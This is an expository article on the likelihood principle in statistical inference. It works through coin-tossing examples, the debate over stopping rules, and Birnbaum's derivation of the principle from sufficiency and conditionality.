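# The likelihood principle and inference without a fully specified model

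## Statistical models, likelihood functions and the ways a model can be missing

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about an unknown quantity from data produced partly by chance. One of the oldest disputes about its foundations concerns the likelihood principle, the claim that, given a statistical model, the likelihood function contains all the evidence in the data about the model's unknown parameter. The statistician Allan Birnbaum made the principle widely known in 1962, when he derived it from two weaker principles that his colleagues trusted more. Applying the principle requires a model, but statisticians often have only part of one, or have one they do not believe.

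### The model and its likelihood

A coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads is tossed ten times. The sample space is the set of 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. If the tosses are independent, a sequence with h heads has probability θʰ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ʰ. This formula gives one probability distribution over the sample space for each value of θ. Such a family of distributions is a statistical model, and θ is its parameter. An experiment, E, consists of the sample space and the model, and the outcome, x, is the sequence the coin produces.

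A statistical model restricts which distributions are considered. A distribution over the 1,024 sequences could be any list of 1,024 non-negative numbers that add up to one. The coin model keeps only a single curve through that set, which excludes every distribution in which one head makes the next more likely. The University of Bath lecture notes *Chapter 1 Introduction* define models in this way, and add that all models originate in somebody's mind, so no arbiter can settle which one is true. Rougier (2017), in *Principles for Statistical Inference*, accordingly accepts the truth of a model only "as a working hypothesis". The parameter can be more than one number or a short list of numbers. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, let θ stand for all the unknown features of the distribution. When only some of these are of interest, the others are called nuisance parameters.

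Suppose the ten tosses give tails, heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads. Before the tosses, one would fix θ and ask how probable each sequence is. Now the sequence is fixed and θ can vary:

L(θ) = θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴.

The likelihood function is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the parameter. For continuous measurements, a probability density replaces the probability. The coin's likelihood peaks at about 0.00119 when θ = 0.6, and is about 0.00098 at θ = 0.5 and 0.00005 at θ = 0.9. These values are not probabilities of θ, so the area under the curve does not have to equal 1, and here it is 1/2,310.

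Now suppose an assistant recorded only the number of heads. There are 210 sequences with six heads, so the probability of this shorter record is 210 θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴, and every value of the likelihood is 210 times as large as before. The larger values give no more information about the coin, because the ratio of the likelihoods at any two values of θ is unchanged. On either record, θ = 0.6 makes the data 1.22 times as probable as θ = 0.5 does. Young, in *Fundamental Theory of Statistical Inference*, likewise treats the two likelihoods as essentially the same.

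Changes of unit have the same effect. A density per thousand pounds is a thousand times the density per pound, and taking logarithms or reciprocals of the data multiplies the density by a factor that depends on the data but not on θ. *Chapter 1 Introduction* follows the statisticians David Cox and David Hinkley in concluding that one should compare parameter values by the ratio of their likelihoods rather than the difference, because these changes do not affect the ratio. Statisticians therefore define the likelihood function only up to a positive constant, meaning a factor that does not depend on θ. A factor that varies with θ would change the shape of the curve and therefore the comparison.

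### Sufficient and ancillary statistics

A statistic is any function of the data, such as the number of heads. It is sufficient if the distribution of the full data, given the statistic's value, does not depend on θ. The number of heads is sufficient in the coin model. Given six heads in ten tosses, each of the 210 possible orders has probability 1/210, whether the coin is fair or badly bent. Someone who had lost the original sequence could draw one of the 210 at random, and the replacement would have the same distribution as the original for every θ.

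There is a quicker test, the factorisation theorem of Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. A statistic s(x) is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into a part that involves θ and only s(x), and a part that does not involve θ at all:

f(x | θ) = g(s(x), θ) h(x).

Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the model. If each toss of a coin tended to repeat the one before, the order of heads and tails would carry information about the parameters, and the number of heads would no longer be sufficient.

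An ancillary statistic is a function of the data whose distribution does not depend on θ. In an example from Berger and Wolpert, an instrument measures an unknown number θ twice, and each reading is too high or too low by exactly 1, with equal probability and independently of the other. The gap between the readings is 0 or 2, each with probability one half, whatever θ is. The gap alone therefore gives no information about θ, but it determines how much the two readings together reveal. If the readings differ, θ must be their midpoint, whereas if they agree, θ could be 1 above or 1 below them.

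Sample size is a more common example. The lecture notes *Chapter 2 Principles for Statistical Inference* point out that the number of observations often results from an uncertain process, and that statisticians seldom consider its distribution. They treat the number as known, which amounts to treating it as ancillary.

### Posteriors, p-values and confidence intervals

Bayesians express their uncertainty about θ before the data as a probability distribution, the prior π(θ). They multiply it by the likelihood and rescale the product so that it integrates to one:

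π(θ | x) = π(θ) f(x | θ) / ∫ π(t) f(x | t) dt.

The result is the posterior distribution. A constant factor in the likelihood appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the assistant with the poorer record reaches the same posterior. With a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1, six heads in ten tosses give a posterior mean of 7/12 for θ and a probability of about 0.73 that the coin is biased towards heads.

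Frequentists treat θ as a fixed unknown constant and assign it no probabilities. They still use the likelihood, for instance when they estimate θ by the value that maximizes it, which is 0.6 for the coin. But they judge the method by its sampling distribution, which describes how its results would vary if one repeated the experiment many times at a given θ, so their judgment depends on outcomes that did not occur.

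A p-value is the probability, under some hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. To test whether the coin is fair against the suspicion that it favours heads, a frequentist adds up the probabilities of six through ten heads from a fair coin and gets 0.377. A confidence interval comes from a rule for turning data into intervals that contain the true θ with a stated frequency, whatever θ is. For 100 independent normal measurements with standard deviation 1, the rule of going from 0.196 below their average to 0.196 above it gives an interval that contains the true mean in 95% of repetitions.

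The faulty instrument example shows how much that can differ from an assessment of the data in hand. Suppose the rule is to name the midpoint if the readings differ, and the value 1 less than their shared reading if they agree. This rule is always right when the readings differ and right half the time when they agree, which makes it a 75% confidence procedure. But anyone who has seen the readings knows which case has occurred, and Berger and Wolpert think that reporting 75% at that stage "seems rather silly". Many frequentists respond by computing the coverage separately for each value of the gap between the readings, which is an ancillary statistic. Much of the argument over the likelihood principle is about how far such conditioning should go.

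### Four routes from data to a typical income

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate the typical income in a town from the incomes of some of its households. The methods she can use depend on what she is willing to assume about the distribution of incomes.

She may believe a full model, for example a lognormal one, in which the logarithms of incomes in the town follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. She takes the typical income to be the median, which is exp(μ) under this model. The sample then has a likelihood function in μ and σ. The average and the spread of the logged incomes are jointly sufficient, σ is a nuisance parameter, and an interval for μ converts directly into an interval for the typical income. Believing the model means believing that it is correctly specified, which Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*,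 defines to mean that some value of its parameter gives the distribution from which the data came.

Or she may use the same lognormal model as a stand-in, knowing it is wrong. Perhaps many pensioners in the town have exactly the same income and a few residents are extremely rich, so that no choice of μ and σ fits. The model is then misspecified. She can still calculate the likelihood and find its peak, but it is no longer obvious what the peak estimates. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, take the target to be the parameter value that minimizes the average of −log f(x | θ) over the true distribution. That value gives the member of the family closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

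For a lognormal stand-in, the best μ is the average of the logged incomes, so exp(μ) is the geometric mean of the incomes, which need not equal their median. If the town had only five households, with yearly incomes of £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £1,000,000, the median would be £30,000 and the geometric mean about £47,000. A statistician who reads exp(μ) as the median would grow more confident in the £47,000 figure as her sample grew. Jewson notes more generally that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, whereas more data generally do not cure a misspecified model.

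A partly specified model fixes some features of the distribution and leaves the rest free. For example, a statistician might know that a survey sampled one in ten households in the north of a town and one in fifty in the south, but assume nothing about the shape of the income distribution in either half. Or she might assume only how the variance of income changes with its mean across districts. Jewson mentions quasi-likelihoods for regression that specify only the mean and the variance. Other partial assumptions are moment conditions, which require the population average of some function g(θ, x) to be zero. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) discusses methods that start from such conditions.

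A partly specified model does not give the probability of the data. A town where everybody earns between 29 and 31 thousand and a town where incomes run from nothing to a million can both have a mean of 30 thousand. The same sample would have very different probabilities in the two towns, so the mean alone does not determine f(x | θ). One remedy is a working likelihood, which the statistician uses like a likelihood without believing that it is the full probability of the data. The lognormal stand-in supplies one. Another remedy is to treat the entire unknown income distribution as the parameter, which Berger and Wolpert's broad definition of θ permits. The typical income is then one feature of a parameter that a short list of numbers cannot describe.

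The remaining possibility is to assume no form for the income distribution and to specify only a loss function l(θ, x), the penalty for naming θ when a household's income is x. The statistician then defines the typical income as the θ with the smallest average loss over the town. Bissiri and colleagues give the absolute error |θ − x| as an example, for which the best θ is the median. In the town of five households, the average absolute error is 202 thousand at the median of 30 thousand, and about 208 thousand at the geometric mean. With squared error, the best θ would be the arithmetic mean, 220 thousand, which is more than four of the five households earn, so the choice of loss decides what "typical" means. This approach can overlap with the partly specified model, since the average absolute error is lowest where as many households earn less than θ as earn more, which can be written as a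 moment condition.

A loss function also has no natural scale. Doubling every penalty does not change the median. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, as McAlinn and Takanashi point out, the probability model fixes the scale of the log-likelihood. Nothing fixes the scale of a loss, which matters when exp(−loss) replaces the likelihood in computing a posterior. Doubling the loss is then like squaring a likelihood, a much bigger change than multiplying it by a constant. For the coin, squaring turns θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ into θ¹²(1 − θ)⁸, the likelihood of twelve heads in twenty tosses, although the coin was tossed only ten times.

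## What the likelihood principle says

### Birnbaum's statement and the weak form

Birnbaum wrote Ev(E, x) for the evidential meaning of outcome x in experiment E. He did not define this quantity directly. He gave conditions under which two evidential meanings are equal, and the likelihood principle is one of them. Giere (1977), in *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence*, reproduces the wording of 1962. It concerns two experiments, E and E′, with the same set of possible values of θ and with densities f(x, θ) and g(y, θ). If outcomes x and y determine "the same likelihood function", then Ev(E, x) = Ev(E′, y). Constant factors do not count, so the condition is that

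f(x, θ) = c g(y, θ) for every θ,

where c is a positive constant.

The equation must hold at every value of θ, not just near the peak, and θ must be the same unknown quantity in both experiments. Six heads in ten tosses and six recoveries among ten patients give the same formula, but the principle does not apply because a coin's bias and a disease's recovery rate are different quantities.

Giere informally states the principle as "the irrelevance of outcomes not actually observed". Rearranging the probabilities of the outcomes that did not occur would not change the likelihood function.

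All this leaves the meaning of Ev rather vague. The University of Bath's *Principles for Statistical Inference* follows the statistician Philip Dawid in treating Ev as the statistician's rule for turning an experiment and its outcome into an inference, such as an estimate or an interval. A rule obeys the likelihood principle if it returns the same inference whenever two likelihood functions are proportional. On this reading, only a rule can obey or violate the principle, not a single inference. A Bayesian and a frequentist may use different rules and still report the same interval from the same data.

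The weak likelihood principle makes the same claim about two outcomes of one experiment. Suppose we record the weather along with ten coin tosses, and it rains on one day in five regardless of the coin. Six heads on a wet day is then a quarter as probable as six heads on a dry day at every θ, so the two records carry the same evidence about the coin. Hardly anyone objects to this. The weak principle is equivalent to the sufficiency principle, that outcomes with the same value of a sufficient statistic carry the same evidence. The factorisation theorem shows that the shape of an outcome's likelihood function is itself a sufficient statistic.

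The controversy is about comparing outcomes from different experiments. Many writers, including the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo, therefore call the unrestricted version the strong likelihood principle. In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2014), Mayo holds that outcomes with proportional likelihoods can still have different implications for θ when they come from different probability models.

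### Fisher, Barnard and Savage

Fisher introduced likelihood in 1922. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon'*, quotes Fisher's definition, which already makes likelihood proportional to a probability rather than equal to it. According to the University of Bath notes, Fisher's 1956 book contains the likelihood principle in almost its modern form.

Fisher continued to use p-values, but he objected to including some unobserved outcomes in their calculation. The biostatistician Roderick Little retells one of his examples in *Seminal Ideas and Controversies in Statistics* (2025). Four plants each have a 3/4 chance of germinating, and the hypothesis is that purple and red flowers are equally likely. All four germinate and all four have red flowers. Given that four plants germinated, the p-value is 1/16, or 0.063. If one also averages over how many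 might have germinated, it is (1/16)(81/256), or 0.020. Fisher asked whether the same four red flowers should be judged non-significant for a better gardener because his plants always germinated. This is an argument for conditioning on an ancillary statistic, the number of plants that germinate. The likelihood principle goes much further, since it excludes every outcome except the one observed.

When Birnbaum presented his derivation of the likelihood principle from sufficiency and conditionality in December 1961, the American statistician Leonard Savage called it "a landmark in statistics". In the discussion of Birnbaum's paper, the British statistician George Barnard claimed the principle as his own. A decade earlier, Barnard had persuaded, or at least startled, Savage with its consequence for stopping rules. Berger and Wolpert report that Savage said he came to take Bayesian statistics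 seriously only through the likelihood principle.

### Nine heads and three tails

A coin lands heads nine times and tails three times, and the last toss is a tail. One experimenter had planned exactly twelve tosses, while another had planned to toss until the third tail. θ is again the probability of heads.

With twelve planned tosses, the three tails can fall in any of 220 arrangements, so the probability of nine heads is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. With the other plan, the last toss must be a tail, which leaves 55 ways to place the other two among the first eleven tosses. The probability of reaching the third tail after nine heads is therefore 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The first likelihood is four times the second at every θ, so by the likelihood principle the two experimenters have the same evidence about the coin.

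Their p-values differ. Suppose both test whether the coin is fair against the suspicion that it favours heads. For twelve planned tosses, the results at least as extreme are nine, ten, eleven and twelve heads, and a fair coin gives

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073.

For the other plan, the extreme results are nine or more heads before the third tail, with no upper limit. They occur exactly when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails, which has probability

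(55 + 11 + 1)/2048 = 67/2048 ≈ 0.033.

At the conventional 5% level, one experimenter rejects the fair coin and the other does not, although they saw the same thing happen.

| Calculation from nine heads and three tails | Twelve tosses planned | Tossing until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, θ = 0.75 against θ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Posterior probability that θ ≤ 0.5, uniform prior | 0.046 | 0.046 |
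| Posterior probability that θ ≤ 0.5, Jeffreys prior | 0.039 | 0.025 |
| One-sided p-value for a fair coin | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Lower 95% confidence bound for θ | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The constants 220 and 55 cancel from likelihood ratios and Bayesian posteriors, so both satisfy the principle, provided the posteriors use the same prior in both experiments. The maximum likelihood estimate, 0.75, is also the same under either plan. But a standard error calculated from the estimate's sampling distribution depends on the plan, so an analysis that satisfies the principle in its estimate can still violate it in its standard error.

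P-values and confidence intervals violate the likelihood principle, as do bias, mean squared error and other measures that average over the sample space. This can happen even when the experiment ends in an ordinary way. The University of Bath notes borrow an example from the statistician Christian Robert in which two models describe a pair of measurements of θ. In one, the measurements are independent and normal with variance 1. In the other, their average has the same distribution, but very large gaps between them are much more common. For any given pair, the likelihood functions are proportional, so a Bayesian with a fixed prior reaches the same posterior under both models. But an estimator that depends on more than the average, such as the first measurement alone, has quite different sampling properties in the two models.

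A Bayesian analysis can still violate the likelihood principle. To avoid putting in personal opinion, some Bayesians choose the prior by a formal rule, which may depend on the experiment's design. Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the experiment locates θ on average over all its possible outcomes. Wolpert derives this prior for both coin experiments in *Statistical Inference*. With a fixed number of tosses, it is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2). With tossing until a fixed number of tails, it is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1), which puts more weight on coins that nearly always land heads. The same nine heads and three tails therefore lead to different posteriors. Reference priors also depend on the model for the data and have the same problem.

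### Why stopping rules drop out

Tossing until the third tail is an example of a stopping rule, a rule for deciding from the data so far whether to take another observation. The ten tosses in the earlier example (T, H, T, T, H, H, T, H, H, H) could have come from several such rules. The statistician Debabrata Basu listed four: toss exactly ten times, toss until six heads have appeared, toss until three heads come in a row, or toss until heads lead tails by two. All four end this sequence at the tenth toss.

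The general result takes one line of algebra. Let p_j be the probability of continuing after the first j observations, which may depend on those observations in any way. To end up with exactly x₁, …, xₙ, the experimenter has to continue n − 1 times and then stop. The probability of this is

p₁ p₂ ⋯ pₙ₋₁ (1 − pₙ) × f(x₁, …, xₙ | θ).

Everything in front of f depends on the data but not on θ, so the likelihood is proportional to the one from an experiment with n fixed in advance. The likelihood principle therefore implies that the evidence in a sequence of observations does not depend on the rule that ended it. This is called the stopping rule principle.

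The factor in front cancels only if the decision to continue depends on θ solely through the data already seen. If an assistant who has secretly weighed the coin decides when to stop, the stopping time itself carries information about θ, and the factor does not cancel. Stopping because the money ran out doesn't cause this problem, unless it ran out for a reason connected with θ.

The result matters to experimenters. Savage, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman pointed out in 1963 that many would like to collect data until they have proved their point, disproved it, or lost patience. Berger and Wolpert describe the opposite problem, in which a trial produces overwhelming results before its planned end. A strict frequentist must then either continue, perhaps harming patients, or stop and lose the error probabilities that the plan guaranteed. Some designs allow early stopping, but they cannot cover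 every situation.

### Optional stopping and error probabilities

The case on the other side starts from what happens to a test when its user may collect more data and test again. Wolpert imagines a client who wants to know whether a true mean is zero. She has taken 100 normal measurements with known standard deviation 1 and found an average of 0.20. This is two standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.0455, so she rejects. It then emerges that she would have taken another 100 measurements if the first 100 had not been significant. With two chances to reject at the 5% level, she would reject a true mean of zero about 8% of the time. To bring that back to 5%, she would need a result more than 2.1 standard errors from zero, and hers is only two.

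If an experimenter can keep sampling indefinitely, the error rate of a 95% interval can reach 100%. Suppose the experimenter stops only when the average is more than K standard errors from zero, for some K above 1.96. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about random sums, guarantees that this happens eventually even if the true mean is exactly zero. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, then always excludes zero, so it is wrong every time the true mean is zero. The medical statistician Peter Armitage noticed that this is awkward for some Bayesians as well. With a uniform prior on the mean, the 95% posterior interval is the same interval, so it is also certain to exclude a true mean of zero.

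Error statisticians, as Mayo calls frequentists of her kind, take this as a decisive objection. In their view, the value of a result depends partly on the probability that the method would mislead, even after the data are in. Birnbaum himself moved towards this position. Giere reports that by 1964 Birnbaum no longer thought the likelihood principle an adequate account of evidence. He came to require that, under any adequate concept of evidence, strong evidence against a true hypothesis should be rare, and he showed that this requirement conflicts with the principle.

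Berger and Wolpert accept the arithmetic but ask what a sensible person should conclude after seeing the data. When a long experiment has ended just beyond K standard errors, values of θ near the average make the data far more probable than zero does. A frequentist who insists on 95% coverage at zero must usually extend the interval to zero, which adds a long stretch of values that fit the data badly. Berger and Wolpert find that less reasonable than leaving zero out.

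They also deny that a Bayesian has to be fooled. The uniform prior doesn't single out zero, but someone who thinks the effect may well be absent should give a value of exactly zero its own positive probability. For example, a prior might put probability one half on a mean of exactly zero and spread the other half as a normal distribution with variance 10. If the experimenter stops after 10,000 observations with an average three standard errors from zero, the posterior probability of zero is about 0.78. This is because the average is only 0.03 from zero, while most of the alternative means in the prior are much farther away. An odd stopping rule might lead the Bayesian to suspect that the experimenter expects the effect to be zero, but the Bayesian should account for that suspicion in the prior.

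That is a good answer for priors of this kind, because if the odds between "zero" and "not zero" start out even and the true value is zero, the probability that the odds against zero ever reach k to 1 is at most 1/k, however long the experimenter goes on. In the milder case of Wolpert's client, with a standard normal prior on the alternatives, her 100 measurements change even odds to about 0.72 to 1 against zero. They therefore slightly favour zero, even though her p-value was low enough to reject it.

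How much protection this gives in practice depends on where the prior comes from. In *Bayesian learning*, de Heide (2021) examines simulations by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who generated many experiments, half with a mean of zero and half with a mean drawn from the prior. Among the experiments that ended with given posterior odds, the two kinds occurred in that ratio, with or without optional stopping. De Heide accepts the result but points out that it averages over means drawn from the prior, which is reassuring to people who believe their prior. Most users of Bayesian tests, however, choose a default prior for convenience, and at a fixed value of the mean the ratio usually doesn't match the posterior odds. For priors that depend on the design, Rouder's check may not even be well defined.

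The argument resumed in 2025, when Little devoted a chapter of his book to it, "Do you like the likelihood principle?", with optional stopping as an illustration. Little favours what he calls calibrated Bayes, which uses Bayesian inference under an assumed model and frequentist properties to choose and assess the model. Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (QRPs are questionable research practices), responds to passages that Little cites from Berger and Wolpert. On her reading, those passages require a frequentist to count whatever the researcher might have done after a disappointing result, even the chance of winning a grant to continue, which she calls "crazy". She argues that a researcher who planned 100 observations, took them and got a p-value of 0.02 may report 0.02, even if she would have been tempted to go on after a worse result.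 Only a researcher who actually kept trying has to report the larger error probability.

Mayo's reply works well where there is a protocol. A written plan fixes the sampling distribution, and temptations do not change it. But a commenter on her post observed that a p-value still requires an assumption about what would have happened with different data, and people who make different assumptions will calculate different p-values. Berger and Wolpert's cases without a plan are more troublesome. If an experimenter dies without recording the stopping rule, for example, a frequentist has to guess it, while someone who follows the likelihood principle can analyze the data without knowing it.

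### What the principle leaves open

The likelihood principle specifies when two inferences should agree, but not what either should be. A rule that ignores the data and always answers "θ = 0.5" satisfies it. So does a Bayesian who is certain from the start that the coin is fair. Two Bayesians with different priors can both satisfy it and disagree about the nine heads and three tails, because the principle concerns comparisons between experiments and does not specify a prior.

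The equality of Ev(E, x) and Ev(E′, y) also does not explain how to read a likelihood function, so some statisticians add the law of likelihood. This law takes the ratio of two likelihoods as the degree to which the data favour one parameter value over another. By this law, the nine heads and three tails favour θ = 0.75 over θ = 0.5 by a factor of 4.8. Lew notes that Birnbaum counted the law as part of the likelihood principle in 1969, whereas many other writers keep them separate. The law compares only single parameter values on the same likelihood function, so it gives no figure for "the coin favours heads", which covers every θ above 0.5. A Bayesian gets such a figure by averaging the likelihood over a prior, but the law does not supply a prior.

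Both the principle and the law assume a specified model for each experiment. They also apply only once there is an outcome, so they do not cover how to design a study. Before the first toss there is no likelihood function, and a sensible planner has to consider all the results that might occur. Stopping rules matter a great deal at that stage. Tossing until the third tail takes 3/(1 − θ) tosses on average, which is 12 for a coin that lands heads three times in four and 300 for one that lands heads 99 times in 100. Berger and Wolpert fully accept this, and regard deciding whether to take another observation as the hardest part of the theory of sequential experiments.

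## Birnbaum's derivation from sufficiency and conditionality

A Bayesian with a fixed prior obeys the likelihood principle automatically, but a frequentist may reject it because nine heads and three tails can give two different p-values. Birnbaum's argument was surprising because it used no prior. As Giere explains, many non-Bayesian statisticians already accepted sufficiency and conditionality, but few endorsed the likelihood principle.

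### The sufficiency principle

Two sequences of ten tosses with six heads each differ only in a way that a table of random numbers could have produced, so it would be strange to draw different conclusions about θ from them. The sufficiency principle rules this out. If T is a sufficient statistic in experiment E, and T(x) = T(x′), then

Ev(E, x) = Ev(E, x′).

Birnbaum's own wording compares x in E with t in a second experiment that records only the value of T. Durbin (1970), in *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*, explains that this means a statistician who has saved the minimal sufficient statistic, which is the most condensed one, can destroy the rest of the record without affecting the evidence.

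Frequentists mostly follow the sufficiency principle in practice, even where their theory does not require it. Suppose a test of whether a coin is fair must have an error rate of exactly 5% in ten tosses. Rejecting at nine or more heads gives 1.1%, and rejecting at eight or more gives 5.5%. To get exactly 5%, one can always reject at nine or ten heads, and at eight heads spin a wheel that lands on "reject" with probability 0.89. Two people with eight heads could then reach opposite verdicts because of the wheel, which has nothing to do with the coin. Few statisticians would do this. In a letter that Giere quotes, Birnbaum took their general refusal as an expression of the sufficiency concept.

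### Two instruments and a coin

*Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) gives the standard case for conditionality. A random device selects one of two normal populations with equal probability, and a statistician takes a single observation from the selected population. The populations have the same unknown mean θ, but one has a much larger variance, and the statistician knows which one was sampled. Later writers usually replace the populations with two measuring instruments and the device with a coin.

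Suppose the precise instrument has a standard deviation of 1 and the imprecise one a standard deviation of 10. The statistician wants to test θ = 0 with an error rate of 5% and a good chance of detecting θ = 10. The natural test rejects when the reading is more than 1.64 standard deviations above zero, which means above 1.64 on the precise instrument and above 16.4 on the imprecise one. A more powerful test, and so a better one by frequentist standards, rejects above about 5 on the precise instrument and above about 12.8 on the imprecise one.

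The second test is more powerful because its false rejection rate differs between the two instruments. The precise instrument separates 0 from 10 almost perfectly, so the test can use a strict threshold there and make almost no false rejections. It can then have a false rejection rate of about 10% on the imprecise instrument and still average 5% over the coin toss. This raises the probability of detecting θ = 10 from 0.63 to 0.69.

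Suppose the coin picks the imprecise instrument, and the instrument reads 14. The p-value for that reading, based on that instrument alone, is 0.08. The more powerful test still rejects θ = 0 at the 5% level, but only because the coin might have picked the other instrument. Cox accepts this test for someone who wants a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubts that it is sensible to want them. He considers the test "surely no good" for someone asking what can be learned from the data in hand.

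Berger and Wolpert give a version of the example without normal distributions, in which a scientist can send a substance to a laboratory in New York or to an equally good one in California. She tosses a coin, it comes up tails, and the California laboratory does the analysis. Nearly everyone agrees that her conclusion should not take into account that the New York laboratory might have done it.

The conditionality principle generalises that answer. Let E* be the mixture experiment in which a coin selects E₁ or E₂, both about the same θ, and the statistician then performs the selected experiment. She records the pair (j, x), where j is the number of the experiment and x its outcome. Then

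Ev(E*, (j, x)) = Ev(Eⱼ, x).

The right-hand side refers to an experiment with no coin toss. Birnbaum allowed any random selection with known probabilities that do not depend on θ. The proof needs only a fair coin, and Basu named this restricted version the weak conditionality principle.

A frequentist seems to lose very little by accepting conditionality. Cox's preferred test is still a frequentist test with a 5% error rate, calculated separately for each instrument, and the only loss is some power.

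### The proof

Take two experiments E₁ and E₂ about the same θ, with probabilities f₁ and f₂. Suppose that outcome x₁ of the first and outcome x₂ of the second have proportional likelihoods:

f₁(x₁ | θ) = c f₂(x₂ | θ) for every θ.

Birnbaum wanted to show that Ev(E₁, x₁) = Ev(E₂, x₂). Sufficiency does not apply directly, since it concerns outcomes of a single experiment. He therefore put both outcomes into one experiment, the mixture E* in which a fair coin picks E₁ or E₂. In E*, the pair (1, x₁) has probability ½ f₁(x₁ | θ), and (2, x₂) has probability ½ f₂(x₂ | θ).

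Next, we define a statistic T on the outcomes of E* that maps (2, x₂) to (1, x₁) and every other outcome to itself. The value of T determines the outcome unless T = (1, x₁), in which case either (1, x₁) or (2, x₂) may have occurred.

T is sufficient if the distribution of the full outcome, given T, does not depend on θ. For every value of T except the merged one, the full outcome is certain, so there is nothing to check. For the merged value, the probability that the outcome was really (1, x₁) is

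½ f₁(x₁ | θ) / [½ f₁(x₁ | θ) + ½ f₂(x₂ | θ)] = c f₂(x₂ | θ) / [c f₂(x₂ | θ) + f₂(x₂ | θ)] = c/(1 + c).

The likelihoods cancel and θ disappears, so T is sufficient. This is the only place where the proof uses proportionality.

Since T has the same value at (1, x₁) and (2, x₂), the sufficiency principle gives

Ev(E*, (1, x₁)) = Ev(E*, (2, x₂)).

The conditionality principle, applied once to each side, gives

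Ev(E*, (1, x₁)) = Ev(E₁, x₁) and Ev(E*, (2, x₂)) = Ev(E₂, x₂).

Putting the three equalities together,

Ev(E₁, x₁) = Ev(E*, (1, x₁)) = Ev(E*, (2, x₂)) = Ev(E₂, x₂),

which is the likelihood principle. The mixture has dropped out of the conclusion, and nobody ever has to perform it.

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, proved a version of the theorem and its converse in the proof-checking language Lean, for finite sample spaces and a finite set of parameter values. Their conditionality principle covers every ancillary statistic, not only coin tosses. They also proved that whenever θ has at least two possible values, some rules satisfy sufficiency but violate the likelihood principle.

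### The proof with nine heads and three tails

Let E₁ be the plan to toss the coin twelve times and E₂ the plan to toss it until the third tail. The likelihoods are 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³, so c = 4. We then toss a separate fair coin to choose which plan to follow.

Suppose the experimenter tells a colleague that she got nine heads and three tails, but not which plan she followed. The probability that she followed the twelve-toss plan is

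220/(220 + 55) = 220/275 = 0.8.

This is the same for a fair coin and for one that lands heads nine times in ten, so the colleague could fill the gap in his record by drawing a ball from an urn with four balls marked "twelve tosses" and one marked "third tail". His completed record would have the same distribution as the experimenter's, whatever θ is. Sufficiency therefore implies that the name of the plan adds no evidence about the coin. Conditionality implies that the evidence under each plan is what it would have been if the experimenter had chosen that plan directly instead of by a toss. The two original experiments must therefore give the same evidence.

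The p-values for a fair coin were 0.073 and 0.033, and no rule for the mixture can respect both sufficiency and conditionality while the separate experiments keep these values. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, use this pair of designs to show which premise a frequentist breaks. Reporting the p-value for the selected plan respects conditionality, but it gives different answers for outcomes that share the value of a sufficient statistic. A frequentist can instead average the two p-values over the coin toss that chose the plan and report 0.053 in either case. This satisfies sufficiency but violates conditionality, because the plan not followed affects the answer.

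The coin experiments have proportional likelihood functions at one pair of outcomes. Berger and Wolpert give an example of two experiments whose likelihood functions are proportional at every pair of corresponding outcomes, yet which look very different to a frequentist. In their example, θ is either 0 or 1, and each experiment has three possible outcomes.

| Probability of the outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 |
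|---|---|---|---|
| E₁, if θ = 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E₁, if θ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.855 |
| E₂, if θ = 0 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| E₂, if θ = 1 | 0.026 | 0.803 | 0.171 |

A natural test concludes that θ = 0 after outcome 1 and that θ = 1 otherwise. In E₁ it errs with probability 0.10 if θ = 0 and 0.09 if θ = 1. In E₂ those probabilities are 0.74 and 0.026. But in both experiments, outcome 1 favours θ = 0 by ten to one, outcome 2 favours θ = 1 by 1.1 to one, and outcome 3 favours θ = 1 by 17.1 to one. If a coin chose between the experiments, the outcome's number alone would therefore be a sufficient statistic, and knowing which experiment was run would add no evidence about θ.

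E₁ is still the better experiment to plan, as Berger and Wolpert accept, because E₂ usually ends in outcome 2, which hardly distinguishes the two values of θ.

### A version with a biased coin

Rougier gives a shorter proof that replaces the fair coin with one whose bias offsets the factor c. In the example of nine heads and three tails, the coin chooses the twelve-toss plan with probability 0.2 and the other plan with probability 0.8. Since 0.2 × 220 and 0.8 × 55 are both 44, the two outcomes of the mixture have the same probability, 44 θ⁹(1 − θ)³, for every θ.

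The proof then needs less than the full sufficiency principle. It needs only the premise that two outcomes of one experiment carry the same evidence if they are equally probable at every θ. Rougier derives this premise from two more basic claims, that the inference depends on the experiment only through its stated model and that it does not depend on how the outcomes are labelled. Swapping the labels of two such outcomes leaves the model unchanged, so the inferences from them must agree.

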